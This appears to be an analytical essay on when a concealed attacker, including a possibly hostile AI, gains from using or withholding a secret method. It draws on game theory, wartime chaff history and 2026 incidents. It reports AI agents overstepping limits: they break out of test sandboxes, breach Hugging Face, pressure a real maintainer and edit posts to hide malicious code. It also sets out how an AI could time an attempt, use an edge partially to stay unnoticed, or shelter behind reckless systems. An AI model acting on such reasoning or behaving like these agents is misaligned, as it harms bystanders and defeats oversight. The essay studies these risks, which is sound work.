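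The formula assumes that the attacker gains only the stakes from each use, which leaves out the main reason for a trial when the aim is to learn strategy. Suppose each use also teaches the attacker something worth I, measured on the same scale as the stakes. The attacker should then act whenever s + I is more than the cost of a use. With stakes of 1 to 6, a lesson worth 2 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 2, and a lesson worth 5 makes it worth acting on any roll. With the doubling stakes, a lesson has to be worth more than 4 to lower the threshold from 16 to 8.

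Curiosity makes an attacker less patient, but how much depends on what he wants to learn. Finding out how well a method works is of little use if the trial has a 90% chance of ruining the method. Knowledge about the opponent, such as how quickly he notices an attack and whom he sends to deal with it, stays useful for longer. An army can learn that much by probing a frontier with a patrol it can spare, while its new weapon stays in the depot. Exposure is therefore a greater obstacle to practice with the decisive method than with expendable ones. How an actor should respond depends on how reliable an untested plan can be.

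Axelrod also assumed that the owner of a surprise cannot influence the stakes. But governments start crises, and companies choose when to launch hostile bids. If the attacker with the doubling stakes could bring about the top occasion every year, the method would be worth 35.2 instead of 16.3. The loss from each use would rise to about 22, so the attacker would no longer use the method when the stakes were only 16, but it would also have no reason to wait. An AI that could create its own opportunities might go from complete quiet to a serious attempt without the long delay expected when dice set the stakes.

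Defenders can also influence the stakes. Axelrod suggests writing treaties in stages of roughly equal importance, such as a phased withdrawal of troops, so that a surprise breach is never worthwhile for either side. A government that breaks such a treaty loses the benefits of the remaining stages. Axelrod and Iliev later remark that criminals selling stolen card numbers, who also face constant stakes, should use their methods as soon and for as long as possible. This is compatible with the advice on treaties because the criminals have no agreement to lose.

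Paulson and Griffin mainly object that the formula has no term for losses after discovery, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany discovered the alleged American bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. In their version, an attacker collects gains while the method stays hidden and suffers losses once it is discovered. They prove that if the gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should either act at once or never act. Waiting can be worthwhile only if the gains fluctuate, so that a better moment might come. In Axelrod and Iliev's results too, the only reason to wait is the chance of higher stakes later. An AI that expected large losses from discovery might never find an attempt worthwhile, at least while discovery remained likely.

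### Knowledge that loses its value in use

In the formula, an attacker either still has a working method or has lost it. Opponents often learn more gradually, by watching what someone does and inferring what he knows. The mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed a theory of this in the 1960s, and *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) surveys it. In the theory, two players play the same game repeatedly, whatever one wins the other loses, and only one of them knows which game it is.

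The standard example has two possible states, A and B, each with probability one half. The informed player chooses a row, top or bottom, and the opponent chooses a column, left or right.

| | State A, left | State A, right | State B, left | State B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a thief knows which of two warehouses receives a daily delivery of silver. It is the north one in state A and the south one in state B. The watchman doesn't know which, and can guard only one of them each night. "Top" means the thief goes north, and "left" means the watchman guards the south. The thief gets 1 if he goes to the warehouse with the silver and finds it unguarded. Each morning the watchman learns where the thief went, but not whether any silver is missing.

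If they play for only one night, the thief should go to the warehouse with the silver. The watchman doesn't know where it is, so he guards the wrong warehouse half the time and the thief gets 1/2 on average. The thief cannot do better, because the watchman can toss a coin to decide which warehouse to guard.

This plan is terrible if they play forever, because the thief's first visit shows the watchman where the silver is. The watchman guards that warehouse from the second night on, so the thief gets 1/2 on the first night and nothing afterwards, and his average per night shrinks towards zero.

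The thief does better by ignoring what he knows and tossing a coin every night. Whichever warehouse the watchman guards, there is a one-half chance that the silver is in the other one and a one-half chance that the coin sends the thief there. His expected gain is therefore 1/4 a night, and it stays at that level because the watchman learns nothing from his movements. By the third night his expected total is 3/4, compared with 1/2 for the thief who went straight to the silver.

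To see why the thief can't get more than 1/4 in the long run, let p be the watchman's current probability that the silver is in the north, and suppose the thief goes north with probability x, regardless of what he knows. He succeeds with probability xp if the watchman guards the south, and (1 − x)(1 − p) if the watchman guards the north. The thief does best by making these equal, which means setting x = 1 − p. He then succeeds with probability p(1 − p) each night, whichever warehouse the watchman guards. This is 1/4 when p is 1/2, 3/16 if the thief has revealed enough to make the watchman 75% sure of either warehouse, and zero if the watchman is certain.

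Each hint gains the thief something extra that night but leaves him with less every later night. The watchman's beliefs also settle as evidence accumulates, so the extra gains average out to zero over an endless game, and the most the thief can guarantee is 1/4.

If the game has a known end, however, the thief can wait to use what he knows. Over ten nights, he can toss his coin for the first nine and go straight to the silver on the tenth, for an expected total of 2.75. Going straight there on the first night would have earned him 0.5. This is close to the treacherous turn, except that the thief gives up a good deal while he waits, because he has to go to the wrong warehouse half the time to keep his secret. Wartime codebreakers face the same problem when acting on a decoded message would show that they had read it. Axelrod mentions the claim that Britain let the Luftwaffe bomb Coventry to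 protect its codebreaking, and notes that other historians dispute it.

A player with private knowledge can do better by using it partly than by using it fully or hiding it. In another of Renault's examples, the informed player earns nothing in the long run if he uses his knowledge fully or ignores it. He can guarantee 1 a round by picking a row at random at the start, with three-to-one odds favouring a different row in each state, and playing it every round. The opponent then becomes 75% sure of one state, which may be the wrong one. An observer who expects a hidden advantage to be either obvious or invisible could miss a player who is using it a little.

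The theory assumes a very capable watchman, who sees every move and, as Renault notes, needs to know the thief's strategy to work out what each move reveals. People watching an AI might have excellent records of its actions and still not know what strategy produced them. The theory also gives the thief an advantage, because he knows from the start where the silver is. An AI that had to find out how an opponent would behave would be more like a thief who has to search both warehouses while the watchman learns from the same visits.

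### Radar-jamming chaff

Britain and Germany could both apply this reasoning to chaff during the Second World War. Chaff consists of strips of metal foil, cut to suit a radar's wavelength, which aircraft drop in huge numbers to fill the enemy's screens with false echoes. The British called it Window and the Germans Düppel. Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* says that both sides knew about it quite early in the war, but held back because neither could be sure the other did. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, Britain feared that the Luftwaffe would copy it and use it against British radar, and Germany had similar fears.

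Both sides feared teaching the enemy to use chaff, which is worse than losing the use of it. Stealth and persistence measure only whether a method will keep working for its owner, so the danger of being copied belongs with Paulson and Griffin's losses. That danger also decided when Britain began using chaff. Rob O'Dell, in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute…*, an essay in the RAF's *Air Power Review*, reports that Churchill authorised it from July 1943, after British engineers had found ways to limit its effect on their own radars. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, had wanted it much sooner, and in an account in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* he recalls urging its use repeatedly for many months before the Air Ministry accepted the risk.

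The British and German governments were each keeping chaff secret from the other, although both had already discovered it. Neither knew about the other's research, so each had to estimate how likely the enemy was to discover chaff. If the British had known about the German tests, they would have had much less reason to wait before using it, but they would still have needed to protect their own radars from a German attack.

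Germany also hesitated to prepare. O'Dell says that when Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, saw the results of German tests in 1942, he banned further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the secret leaked. The ban cannot have been complete, because a wartime timetable in *Düppel considerations* records that the German air ministry called for immediate countermeasures in October 1942 and that a test station reported on the jamming the following January. But the engineers did not demonstrate a modified radar until 10 August 1943, more than two weeks after the British attack. If O'Dell is right, Göring's secrecy harmed Germany's defences more than Britain's.

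The British first dropped chaff over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who started work at Bomber Command the next day, reports in *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006) that only 12 of 791 bombers (1.5%) failed to return, compared with the usual rate of about 5%. He estimates that chaff saved about 180 airmen that night.

The benefit did not last. O'Dell gives losses of 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1% for the next three raids on Hamburg, all within ten days of the first. If losses without chaff would have been the usual 5%, chaff seems to have saved 3.5% of the force on the first night, then 2.8%, 1.4% and 0.9%. The difference between the first two nights is only five or six bombers, which could be luck, but the decline by the third raid is probably too large to be luck. Britain had withheld chaff for much longer than a month, but Dyson writes that within a month losses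 were back to 5% and chaff was no longer saving lives.

The Germans recovered largely by changing how they used their fighters. Until then, ground controllers had tracked a single bomber by radar and guided a single fighter to it. Chaff made that impossible, but the cloud of foil showed where the bombers were as a group. Controllers began broadcasting a running commentary on the group's position, and pilots flew into the group and looked for targets themselves. By early 1944 most night fighters also had a new radar that worked on frequencies the chaff did not affect. In March, 95 of the 795 bombers sent to Nuremberg (11.9%) failed to return, the most Bomber Command lost on any raid of the war.

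Chaff was only partly to blame for that. It was a clear night, and German pilots could see the bombers' vapour trails. For months the Luftwaffe had also been tracking British bombers by the signals from their navigation and warning radars, which the crews left on because they thought the equipment protected them. The RAF did not know about this tracking. An attacker deciding whether to use a method again may not know how much the opponent has already learned from it.

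### Methods that kept working after exposure

Chaff itself did not become useless. It continued to confuse the radars that aimed German anti-aircraft guns and searchlights, even after the fighters had found ways round it. O'Dell notes that Germany doubled its heavy anti-aircraft batteries, yet the number of bombers they shot down barely rose in late 1943. On one night in March 1944, strong winds scattered the foil, and radar-guided guns accounted for 50 of the 72 bombers lost. The Germans had known exactly what chaff was for eight months by then, but replacing thousands of gun radars is a much bigger job than giving pilots new orders. (Dyson's statement that chaff had stopped saving lives therefore goes too far.)

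Oboe, a British system that guided bombers by radio beams, lasted even longer, partly through deception. The Germans captured a set in January 1944 and were jamming its signals within a week, and the share of bombs hitting the target fell from 90% to less than 25%. The British switched to versions they had prepared on other wavelengths but kept transmitting the old signal as a decoy. O'Dell says the deception worked for more than six months. The Germans' apparent success in jamming the old signal seems to have delayed their discovery of its replacement.

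Slow repairs have the same effect in computing. Axelrod and Iliev describe Chinese espionage against American companies, which China denies. The targets often discovered the spying, but it continued because many of them had not installed fixes for publicly known flaws. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30% of published flaws still had no fix a month later. If an attacker has many possible targets, a method that one of them has learned to block may keep working against the others for years.

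Axelrod and Iliev may have expected defenders to adapt faster than they do. In September 2010, after Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler, China stopped exporting rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China controlled 97% of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev judged that China had wasted a highly persistent method on a minor dispute and could not use it in the same way again. But in 2025 China again restricted exports of several rare earths, and some foreign carmakers had to halt production for lack of parts. After fifteen years' warning, other countries still depended on Chinese supplies because these were cheap and new mines and refineries are expensive.

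Opponents can also fail to notice a method. German night fighters carried guns that fired upwards, so a pilot could fly beneath a bomber, where the crew couldn't see him, and shoot it down at close range. By 1945 these guns accounted for half of the night fighters' victories, according to O'Dell. Dyson says that they destroyed thousands of bombers while his section did not know they existed. Most of the witnesses died or became prisoners, so the British had few chances to learn from the attacks. In his essay for MIT Technology Review, Dyson recalls that most of the men who were shot down and got home had never seen a fighter. They remembered a sudden burst of cannon fire.

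Bomber Command told its crews that their chances of survival would improve with experience. Dyson tested this by comparing experienced and new crews on the same raids and found that they were equally likely to die, which suggested a form of attack that gave nobody time to react. His superiors never accepted the result. Dyson blames his section, and himself in particular, for not taking it seriously enough, because they might otherwise have discovered the guns in time to respond.

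## What a failed attempt reveals about intentions, and whether people respond

People give an AI that works for them tasks and access on the assumption that it is not hostile. If they catch it trying to take something it shouldn't have, they learn something about its aims as well as its method. By contrast, when a German night fighter shot down a bomber from below, a surviving crew could have told the British about a new method of attack, but the British already knew the pilot was hostile.

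Suspicion makes every method harder for a plotter, while blocking one method leaves all the others available. Suppose an employer discovers that his bookkeeper has forged an invoice. He can quickly tighten the rules on invoices, but because he now distrusts her, he will also review five years of her expense claims and wonder why she wants the key to the safe the next time she asks for it.

### How one act changes the meaning of others

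Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1% chance that her AI system is hostile, meaning that it would take control from people if it could. The system then forges her signature on an approval form, which a hostile system is 50 times as likely to do as a harmless one. Her new estimate should be

P(hostile, given the forgery) = (0.01 × 50) ÷ (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.50 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 34%

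The next day the system asks for access to the payroll records. Suppose a hostile system is three times as likely as a harmless one to ask for this. Before the forgery, the request would have raised her estimate from 1% to 3%, and she would probably have granted it without much thought. Now it raises her estimate from 34% to 60%. The order of events doesn't change the final estimate, so she should also review the requests she granted last year.

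A failed attempt is stronger evidence of bad intentions when harmless systems rarely do the same thing. The amount of damage matters much less. A faulty software update could shut down a hospital and reveal nothing about anyone's intentions, while the forgery might harm nobody and still be evidence of intent.

Many acts are more ambiguous than a forgery. If a hostile system is only three times as likely as a harmless one to do something, a single instance raises a 1% probability of hostility to about 3%, but five independent instances multiply to a factor of 243 and raise it to 71%. The instances may not be independent, though. If developers had trained a harmless system to finish its tasks by almost any means, that one fault could produce all five acts, and the last four would add little evidence to the first. People who disagree about whether a run of minor incidents amounts to a warning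 often disagree about whether the incidents are independent.

### What one copy reveals about the rest

A human plotter who gets caught exposes himself and perhaps a few friends. An AI model can run as thousands of copies with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Given the same instructions and the same history, each copy has the same chance of doing any particular thing. An operator who becomes 34% sure that one copy is hostile should therefore be about as worried about the others, even those that have behaved well for a year. An AI would find it harder to treat one copy as expendable than an army would a patrol, because people who caught that copy would learn about all of them.

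Investigators can also return a model to the moment before the act and run it again, which they can't do with a human suspect. Anthropic did this in September 2026, when it assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during computer-security tests. In one incident, an internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real. In most of the reruns the model carried on, so its stopping the first time may just have been luck.

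One copy's behavior is therefore weak evidence of how often the others would do the same. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a tester who runs it 43 times has a 65% chance of seeing no misbehavior. The evidence also weakens when a developer retrains the model, because the new version has different weights. Anthropic simulated the most serious of those incidents and found that Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

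### The AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught Mythos 5 acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data, on simulated networks. To test the limits of the models' abilities, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

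In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the runs live, but on the morning of 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour.

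During the test, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether this belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work to continue from. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It still attacked in every run they observed with sixteen added facts. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

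The model often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that he must be an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect the motive was to finish the task.

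They then tried eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios, each with a set target and a temptation to attack someone else.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
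| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would remain outside a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

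Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October, reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about a fifth. Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Online discussions of AI risk often mention another event from the same month, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That was a separate incident with a different tester and target, and it ended before AISI's trouble began. The only overlap is that GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part in both. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that people were lumping such cases together even though different failures were behind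 them. He said their common feature was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of what its models did while being tested on very hard security exercises. The test environment was meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions. They left each other messages, searched other companies' systems for solutions, and over several days broke into Hugging Face and took some private data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed were among those 198.

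Most of the agents were copies of one internal research model, but they did not all behave alike. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of that year's incidents by Georgetown University researchers, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Some refused, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". The copies had seen different messages by then, and some that hesitated went ahead after another agent urged them on.

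Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from beginning to end, though the company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI could have known much sooner. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what this meant and let the tests resume. The blogger thezvi is harsher in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, saying that OpenAI had received repeated warnings that something like this was coming.

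OpenAI then quarantined the research model's weights and paused some of its training. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during training and tests that let them use tools. After one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

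### Noticing the act and tracing it to an AI

Exposure would deter an AI only if, after a failed attempt, people were likely to notice the act, trace it to an AI, read it as a sign of what the system intends, and respond in a way the AI would want to avoid. The AI would also have to anticipate this. When the models in Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios held back, their main reasons were that an attack would be wrong or wouldn't work, rather than that people might punish them. But the agent that tidied up its posts after a challenge was at least responding to the risk that people would see what it had done.

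There is moderate evidence that people notice such incidents. AISI took three days to notice, and OpenAI took eight days from the time its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of its four incidents, which happened in January 2026. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed that incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is good evidence that its own tests contained few other cases.

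These delays may be longer than future ones, because almost nobody was watching. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But these agents mostly made little effort to hide. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, yet one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. A system that tried to hide would be harder to catch, and nobody can know how many incidents went unnoticed.

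The evidence that people can trace a noticed act to an AI is strong for tests and weak elsewhere. Lemieux and Abouzeid grouped the incidents of 2026 into 16 entries and rated their confidence that an autonomous agent was responsible as high for 13 of them. But they included only incidents with a public first-hand source, so they would have missed an AI attack that everyone blamed on human criminals. Most of the sources were developers reporting on their own models, so high confidence is unsurprising.

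The one entry from ordinary use was a blog post in which an agent attacked a volunteer programmer who had rejected its work. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate attribution in that case as low, because an anonymous person was running the agent and may have contributed to the post. Hugging Face worked out within days that its intruder was an AI, but didn't learn whose AI it was until OpenAI checked its own records. If the agents had been running on a stranger's rented computers, there might have been no company to come forward. Attribution could be even harder for a disease. Scientists still disagree about where Covid came from, and it would be harder for them to show that an AI had helped design a virus.

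### Reading intent

The evidence is weakest on whether people can infer a system's aims from its actions. Lemieux and Abouzeid had high confidence in the cause of only one of their 16 entries, an economic experiment on price-setting. Their confidence was medium for seven and low for eight. Investigators have offered three accounts of the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face thinks the agents were trying to steal the answers. The evaluation group METR found that they mostly joined out of curiosity about how the test was scored, hoping to trick the scoring. OpenAI reports that most of them already had the correct answer and wrongly believed they also had to show the intended method.

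In July, Anthropic described its own cases as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had been reckless. It admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

None of these investigations found a plan to gain power over people. The models were trying to solve the exercises they had been given, or had drifted into helping each other with them, and were willing to harm strangers along the way. This is misalignment, but of a different kind from that of Bostrom's patient plotter, which would probably have behaved better. Suppose an observer thinks a model is 90% likely to be careful, 9% likely to be reckless and 1% likely to be a patient plotter, and that these types would attack an outsider in 0.1%, 20% and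 1% of such tests, respectively. After seeing one attack, the observer should be about 95% sure that the model is reckless, and should lower the probability that it is a plotter from 1% to about 0.5%.

The forgery had the opposite effect on the operator's estimate because harmless systems hardly ever forge signatures. Reckless systems attack outsiders fairly often, so the July incidents are good evidence of recklessness but poor evidence of hostility. A hostile system whose attempt failed could therefore benefit from the existence of reckless ones, because people would already have an innocent-sounding explanation for what it did.

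But people can act before they settle the question of intent. OpenAI paused its training while the motive was still in dispute. Suppose the operator thinks that leaving a hostile system running is ten times as bad as shutting down a harmless one. She should shut it down once she thinks the probability that it is hostile is above one in eleven, or about 9%, and her estimate of 34% is well above that. If shutting it down would lose her company so much business that she considers the two mistakes equally bad, she should wait until her estimate reaches 50%. Two people who agree about what happened can therefore disagree about whether to shut the system down.

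### The dispute over warning shots

Some writers on AI policy expect a visible attack to cause alarm and then restrictions. They argue that governments are bad at acting on forecasts but much better at responding to something that has already gone wrong. They also think early failures are fairly likely, because developers replace their models often, which may leave a model little time to act, and because a model that is very good at some things and poor at others could easily misjudge its chances. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), which the Washington think tank CNAS published six days after OpenAI's disclosure, treats the Hugging Face break-in as a warning of this kind and urges the US government to respond.

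Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would respond to a failed attempt. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they point out that people used to say the world would take notice if an AI were seen lying to its makers or trying to escape. Both then happened in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". The essayist Gwern Branwen likewise expects that after an ambiguous incident, people will patch the problem and forget about it.

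They argue in part that the signs will stay ambiguous while the systems are weak. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence tries to escape in a few contrived tests rather than destroying a tenth of the planet, and by the time another system tries harder, people no longer treat such attempts as news. They also expect any large disaster to come from a fairly stupid AI, because they think a superintelligent one would not fail. Developers could then blame the person who misused it, or argue that a smarter AI would have been safer.

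Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people respond sensibly to shocks. Covid killed millions, and a laboratory leak was at least a possible cause, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continues largely without restriction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a shock mostly helps people who have a plan ready, and that opponents of superintelligence should prepare one now.

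They chose examples that suit their case, but they acknowledge that American regulators investigate every aeroplane crash in depth and have made fatal accidents extremely rare, which shows that people can respond very well to visible failures. They reply that engineers understand aeroplanes well enough to find out what went wrong, whereas AI developers just retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

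The events of 2026 partly test these predictions, which Yudkowsky and Soares made in August 2025. OpenAI did more than "shrug" when it delayed its most important training, at what it calls significant cost, and described the incident as a "warning shot" for the world. The press treated the incident as new rather than as an old story, and a reporter for Fortune (2026) called it the first significant autonomous AI hack. In September OpenAI introduced a system for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

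The investigations also went further than retraining. Anthropic and AISI reran the models from chosen moments with altered evidence. But Anthropic could not find a root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found that more alignment training made such reasoning less common, which may explain why its newer models did better. Reducing the behavior through training without knowing its cause is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares said developers would do.

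In August OpenAI said that it would not go ahead with its largest run until smaller ones had given it more evidence that its models behave as intended. An optimist would say that one incident was enough to make a developer hold back its most ambitious project. A pessimist would reply that the developer still decides for itself when the evidence is good enough.

The evidence that developers act on what they find is therefore strong, even though it comes mostly from the developers themselves, who have reason to make their response look good. The evidence that governments will impose restrictions is much weaker. A think tank's appeal shows only that somebody wanted a response. The incidents also harmed few people, so they are a poor guide to how governments would react to a disaster.

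If people do react, their response could also include using more AI. Hugging Face stressed that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. A company that fears attack by fast, tireless agents has a good reason to buy similar agents to defend itself.

Because OpenAI controlled its research model's weights, it was able to lock them away, and every copy lost its chance to act. For an AI that wanted power, that is about the worst result of a failed attempt short of deletion. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones that anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon. If one of those open models attacked somebody, its developer could withdraw it from its own servers but could not recall the copies on other people's computers.

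## Failures that cannot be undone

OpenAI locked away the model's weights, so it could still restart the model. Deleting every copy would have made that impossible. Successful retraining would have left a working system that was no longer disposed to try again.

A failure is irreversible for an actor if nothing it can do afterwards will restore the prospects it had before. Losing resources, such as money, soldiers or computing time, is seldom irreversible, because an actor with something left can usually rebuild. Losing a position is harder to reverse, because regaining it depends on other people. A sacked minister, for example, needs others to give back her office, her access and perhaps their trust. The loss is most final when an actor stops existing or stops holding the goals it acted for, because then no one is left who wants to recover what was lost.

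For an AI, that last loss means deletion, retraining, or replacement by a newer model. Developers routinely change what their models do, whereas people rarely lose their goals by force. A man can spend twenty years in prison without changing his mind. But an AI's goal may survive its deletion if another system shares it, just as a revolutionary's goal may survive his death if he leaves a party behind.

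### Surviving many trials

If each trial independently carries the same chance, d, of permanently ruining the actor, the chance of surviving n trials is (1 − d)ⁿ. Even with only a 5% chance of ruin per trial, the chance of surviving 14 trials is about 49%.

Fourteen is also the number of trials a strategist needs to distinguish, by scientific standards, a method that wins 20% of its contests from one that wins 80%. The table gives the chance of surviving those fourteen trials, and of surviving each of three other series of trials from the earlier calculations about noise.

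| What the trials are for | Trials | Ruin risk 0.1% each | 1% each | 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between a 20% and an 80% method, right four times in five | 2 | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |
| Telling 20% from 80% by scientific standards | 14 | 98.6% | 87% | 49% |
| Choosing between a 50% and a 60% method, right four times in five | 70 | 93% | 49% | 3% |
| Telling 50% from 60% by scientific standards | 780 | 46% | 0.04% | practically nil |

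A strategist can learn crude lessons even when trials are dangerous, but fine lessons take too many trials. To have a 90% chance of getting through all 780 trials without an irreversible failure, the strategist would have to keep the risk of such a failure below about one in 7,400 per trial.

The formula overstates the risk for a learner whose trials get safer over time. If the first trial carries a 5% risk and each later trial carries four fifths of the risk of the one before, the actor has about a 78% chance of surviving indefinitely, because the risks shrink fast enough to add up to only 25%. A cautious actor would therefore start with its safest trials and hope to learn from them how to make the others less dangerous, which works only if the safe trials resemble the dangerous ones.

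A series of losses can also cause ruin, even if each loss is recoverable on its own. In the gambler's ruin problem, a player bets one coin at a time until she reaches a target or has nothing left. Suppose she starts with five coins and wants ten. If she wins each bet with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p, her chance of reaching the target is 1 ÷ (1 + (q/p)⁵). She reaches it 88% of the time if her chance of winning each bet is 60%, but only 12% of the time if it is 40%. If she staked all five coins on one bet instead, her chances of reaching the target would be 60% and 40% respectively.

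A player with an edge does better in many small contests than by risking everything at once, and the reverse is true for a player without one. An AI that could usually beat people in small contests would therefore have little reason to stake everything on a large one, provided that it lost only resources when it was beaten.

Reserves protect a player who has an edge. If she wins 60% of her one-coin bets and plays forever against someone with unlimited money, her chance of eventually going broke is 67% if she starts with one coin, 13% with five and under 2% with ten. Reserves do not reduce the constant risk d, which covers failures such as a plotter's execution that money cannot prevent.

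### Traps

Learning theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, the reward it misses compared with some standard, such as the best policy available. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. A learner that can recover from any mistake can achieve this by trying everything, because early mistakes hardly matter in a long enough average. Recovery is possible if every situation can lead back to every other, or if someone resets the learner, as when a chess program starts a new game. A trap is a state from which the learner can never get back to good outcomes. After a single fall into one, the learner keeps missing reward, so its average regret no longer shrinks towards zero.

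The smallest example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use to show why learners need some further assumption. There are two actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and nothing reveals in advance which is which. However intelligent the learner is, it cannot guarantee itself a good result. (Yudkowsky's claim that humanity gets only one critical try with superintelligence places people in much the same position.)

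Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a stronger result about agents with a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. Such an agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The guarantee is modest in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap where no action earns any reward still counts as optimal. The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly the highest possible reward forever.

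Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and his co-authors call the second outcome incapacitation, because anything that acts freely in the real world has ways of destroying itself, even with everyday objects.

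The key step in the proof is that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button nine times and then gives up on it. Some possible world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in that world the tenth press brings the highest reward for ever. The guarantee covers that world too. If the agent never pressed the button again, it would keep falling short there by a fixed amount, which would break the guarantee. So it must press a tenth time and, by the same reasoning, an eleventh. The same holds for every course of action that a program could specify, in every recognisable situation that keeps coming up. If one of those courses has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same survival formula as before, which goes to zero as n grows.

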